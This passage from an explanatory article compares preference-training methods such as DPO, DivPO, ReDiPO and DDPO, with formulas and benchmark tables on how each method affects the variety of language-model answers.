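where sim is the similarity of two answers' embeddings. An answer scores low if even one other answer resembles it. If 30 of the 32 candidates suggested coffee and two suggested tea in nearly the same words, the tea answers would score as low as the coffee ones. The formula rewards answers with no near-duplicate, which is not quite the same as rewarding rare classes.

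Samuel and colleagues trained three models on about 5,500 open-ended prompts, then tested the models on NoveltyBench, a benchmark that groups answers serving the same purpose and counts the groups. The table shows the average number of groups in ten answers.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After DPO | After DivPO | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
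| OLMo-3-7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

DivPO did not make any of these models more varied than it already was. On Llama, it prevented most of the loss of variety that DPO caused, which fits the results on general requests in the original DivPO study. Qwen's ten answers contained fewer than three kinds on average, so DivPO, which relies on the model's samples, had few different answers to choose from.

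A control experiment on OLMo provides the most direct evidence about data composition. When Samuel and colleagues paired the filtered answers at random, the model scored 5.8, barely above the starting model's 5.6. When they selected pairs for distinctiveness, it scored 7.4. Both runs used the same candidates and loss, so the choice of pairs caused the difference. Without the rewriting step, the score was 6.6.

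After ReDiPO, all three models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests, but Llama's accuracy at following checkable instructions fell from 74% to 68%. The rewriting can also change the answer it is supposed to preserve. One of the researchers checked 30 rewrites per model and found that only 70% of Qwen's kept the original topic at least partly.

### Copying a target distribution

Neither method aims for particular proportions. Fine-tuning on a sample of human answers does, because imitation copies how often each answer occurs as well as what it says. Skobelev and colleagues, whose survey results came up earlier, measure success with the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. Their collision ratio divides the model's chance by the human one:

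$$R=\frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

Here $q$ is the model's distribution over answers and $p$ is the target distribution. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means that its answers are too varied.

In the survey experiments, each training prompt described a demographic group and listed the answer options, and the model learned to reply with one person's choice. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. Smaller datasets could make the ratio worse. On one survey, they raised Qwen3.5-2B's ratio from 0.99, almost exactly the human level, to as much as 2.22.

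A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that a model's answers match the population's. If a model suggests coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%, two of its answers are as likely to be the same as two from a population with the opposite tastes. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured how much probability would have to move between answers to match the survey responses. The typical figure fell from 32–76% before training to 6–11% after training on all the data.

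They also prove a limit on the error:

$$\Big|\sum_a p(a)^2-\sum_a q(a)^2\Big|\;\le\;\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Imitation training reduces the divergence on the right, which becomes large when the model drops an answer that people give. If 20% of people choose tea, a model that suggests it one time in a million has a divergence of 2.26, compared with 0.04 for a model that suggests it 10% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning therefore discourages the model from dropping a recorded answer, while DPO on one label per pair encourages it. Skobelev and colleagues note that later preference training can widen the gap again, however much data there is, because the optimum of that training need not match the human distribution.

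The programming experiment is the paper's main evidence that models can be too varied. It compared the structure of model-written Python programs with that of human solutions to the same contest problems. Two Qwen models started with ratios of 0.74 and 0.84, and fine-tuning on human solutions raised them to 0.92 and 1.00. But the human programs had all passed the contest's tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python. Before fine-tuning, only 43% and 14% of the two models' outputs did. Some of the extra variety may therefore have come from incorrect programs.

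This approach needs a good sample of the answers people should see. DivPO and ReDiPO don't, so they are more practical for stories and everyday requests.

### Simpler changes to the data

A developer could try to keep tea as an answer by balancing the classes so that coffee and tea are preferred equally often. The experiments with opinion surveys showed that balancing pulls the model towards an even split in SFT but only preserves the reference model's split in DPO.

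Another way to balance the data is to limit how often each answer appears. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses each response in at most two pairs to prevent overfitting, and ReDiPO has a similar cap. Neither paper appears to isolate the cap's effect on variety. The cap also applies to each differently worded answer separately, so 50 versions of a coffee recommendation could still outnumber one tea recommendation.

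*Weighting rare answers.* The earlier odds formula shows how much weight tea would need. Let $T$ be the odds of coffee over tea that the developer wants, $R$ the reference model's odds, and $q$ the weighted share of comparisons that coffee wins. Then

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\left(\frac{T}{R}\right)^{\beta}$$

The drinks company has 950 wins for coffee and 50 for tea. If the reference model is even-handed and the company wants a 95 to 5 split in the answers too, at $\beta=0.1$ it needs $q=57\%$. It can get there by counting every tea win 14 times. The result is extremely sensitive to that number:

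| Weight on each tea win | Tea's share at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | about one in six trillion |
| 14 | 5% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 25 | 94% |

The weight must apply only to tea's wins, because giving more weight to every comparison between coffee and tea wouldn't change the optimal odds between them. Weighting also can't raise the odds of an answer that never wins. The right weight depends on the reference model's odds, which differ from prompt to prompt. If the reference model actually favoured coffee 4 to 1, a weight of 14 would leave tea with only about 1%.

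Samuel and colleagues tested a related method, DDPO, which weights each pair by how distinctive its chosen answer is. On Qwen3-4B, DDPO produced more variety than ReDiPO, with 6.8 groups in ten answers compared with 5.9. But accuracy on checkable instructions was 57% with DDPO and 82% with ReDiPO, and the DDPO model complied with 30% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for the ReDiPO model and 4% for the original model. The weighting may not have caused all of this damage, because the training texts also differed. DDPO used human-written stories, while ReDiPO used answers from the models themselves.

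In theory, keeping several labels per pair helps, because a single recorded vote for the losing answer stops DPO from pushing that answer's probability to zero. Direct evidence is hard to find. *DPL* (2025) reports that a method built for disagreement among annotators learned the diversity of their preferences better than existing methods, on both general instructions and summaries. However, the method also changes the training objective and drops the reference model, so the result doesn't show what extra labels would achieve by themselves. A cleaner test would be to train models on the same pairs with one, three and ten labels each, then count how many classes of answer survive.

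*Keeping ties.* Developers often discard pairs whose answers are about equally good, as Meta did for Llama 3. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, studied what happens to such answers. For the translation task, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They paired the best with the worst as a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tie.

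Given new pairs of equally good translations, a model trained only on clear pairs nearly always gave one of the two a preference probability close to 100%. At $\beta=0.1$, training typically changed the log-odds between two such translations by about 130 nats. Adding tied pairs to the training data, with the marginally better translation marked as the winner, reduced this change to about 50 nats and kept the model closer to the reference model, but it also made the translations worse. Two modified losses that recognise ties avoided most of that drop in quality, and typically changed the log-odds by 13 to 20 nats.

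Chen and colleagues did not measure the variety of the models' output, so the benefit for minority answers is an inference. Labeling coffee and tea as tied, like balancing the labels, can keep tea from disappearing but can't restore it. DivPO's persona pairs go further by marking the rarer answer as preferred when two answers tie.

### Odd answers and wrong ones

A rule that rewards rarity may also reward strangeness. For the title "The Eyes of the World", a model trained with ordinary DPO kept using words such as "witness" and "global". DivPO nearly doubled the number of distinct words, but one of its lists was "Amulet Vigilant Omens Renaissance Aesthete". When Llama wrote full stories from DivPO's word lists, one mentioned "the Chimarera" and another "Echter harmonies". The reward model scored these stories only slightly lower than DPO's, 0.175 against 0.180. Readers might penalize the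 odd wording more, so human ratings would be a better check on the threshold.

Factual questions have many more wrong answers than right ones, so a rare answer is more likely to be wrong, and a lenient reward model may accept it. Samuel and colleagues warn against using ReDiPO on factual or tightly constrained tasks for this reason. A correctness check would remove most of this risk in mathematics, but most open-ended requests have no such check.

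Errors can also exaggerate the loss of variety that these methods try to repair, as they did in Olmo 3's programming answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts variety in meaning only among outputs that meet a quality standard, and reports more of it after preference training than before any post-training. Some of the 8 or 9 groups found in ten base-model answers may contain answers nobody would want, so those scores are not a sensible target.

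### Deciding what counts as a class, and how much it should get

Automatic measures of rarity don't require developers to define classes of answers, but the choice of measure still determines which differences count. The prompt for DivPO's language-model judge mentions unusual words and phrase structure, not viewpoints or methods. New wordings of the majority opinion don't help preserve a minority opinion. Labelling answers by the feature that matters is more reliable, but someone has to know in advance which feature that is. People who would miss an answer are often better placed to say so than the developers who chose the categories.

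Equal shares then depend on how the developer defines the classes. With coffee and tea as the only classes, coffee gets half the answers. If the developer divides tea into black and green, coffee gets a third, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Lanchantin and colleagues want equally rewarded responses to be equally probable. Like exact preference matching, this favours whichever class has more acceptable wordings.

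An even spread is a reasonable aim for invented names or story ideas, where small errors do little harm. An even spread would be a bad aim for medical advice, where a standard treatment and a last resort may both be acceptable but shouldn't appear equally often. Matching answers to their shares in a survey suits simulations of a population, but on questions of fact it would train a model to repeat popular misconceptions. In many other cases, a minimum share for each class of answer may be enough, and a developer can set one without deciding the exact proportions.
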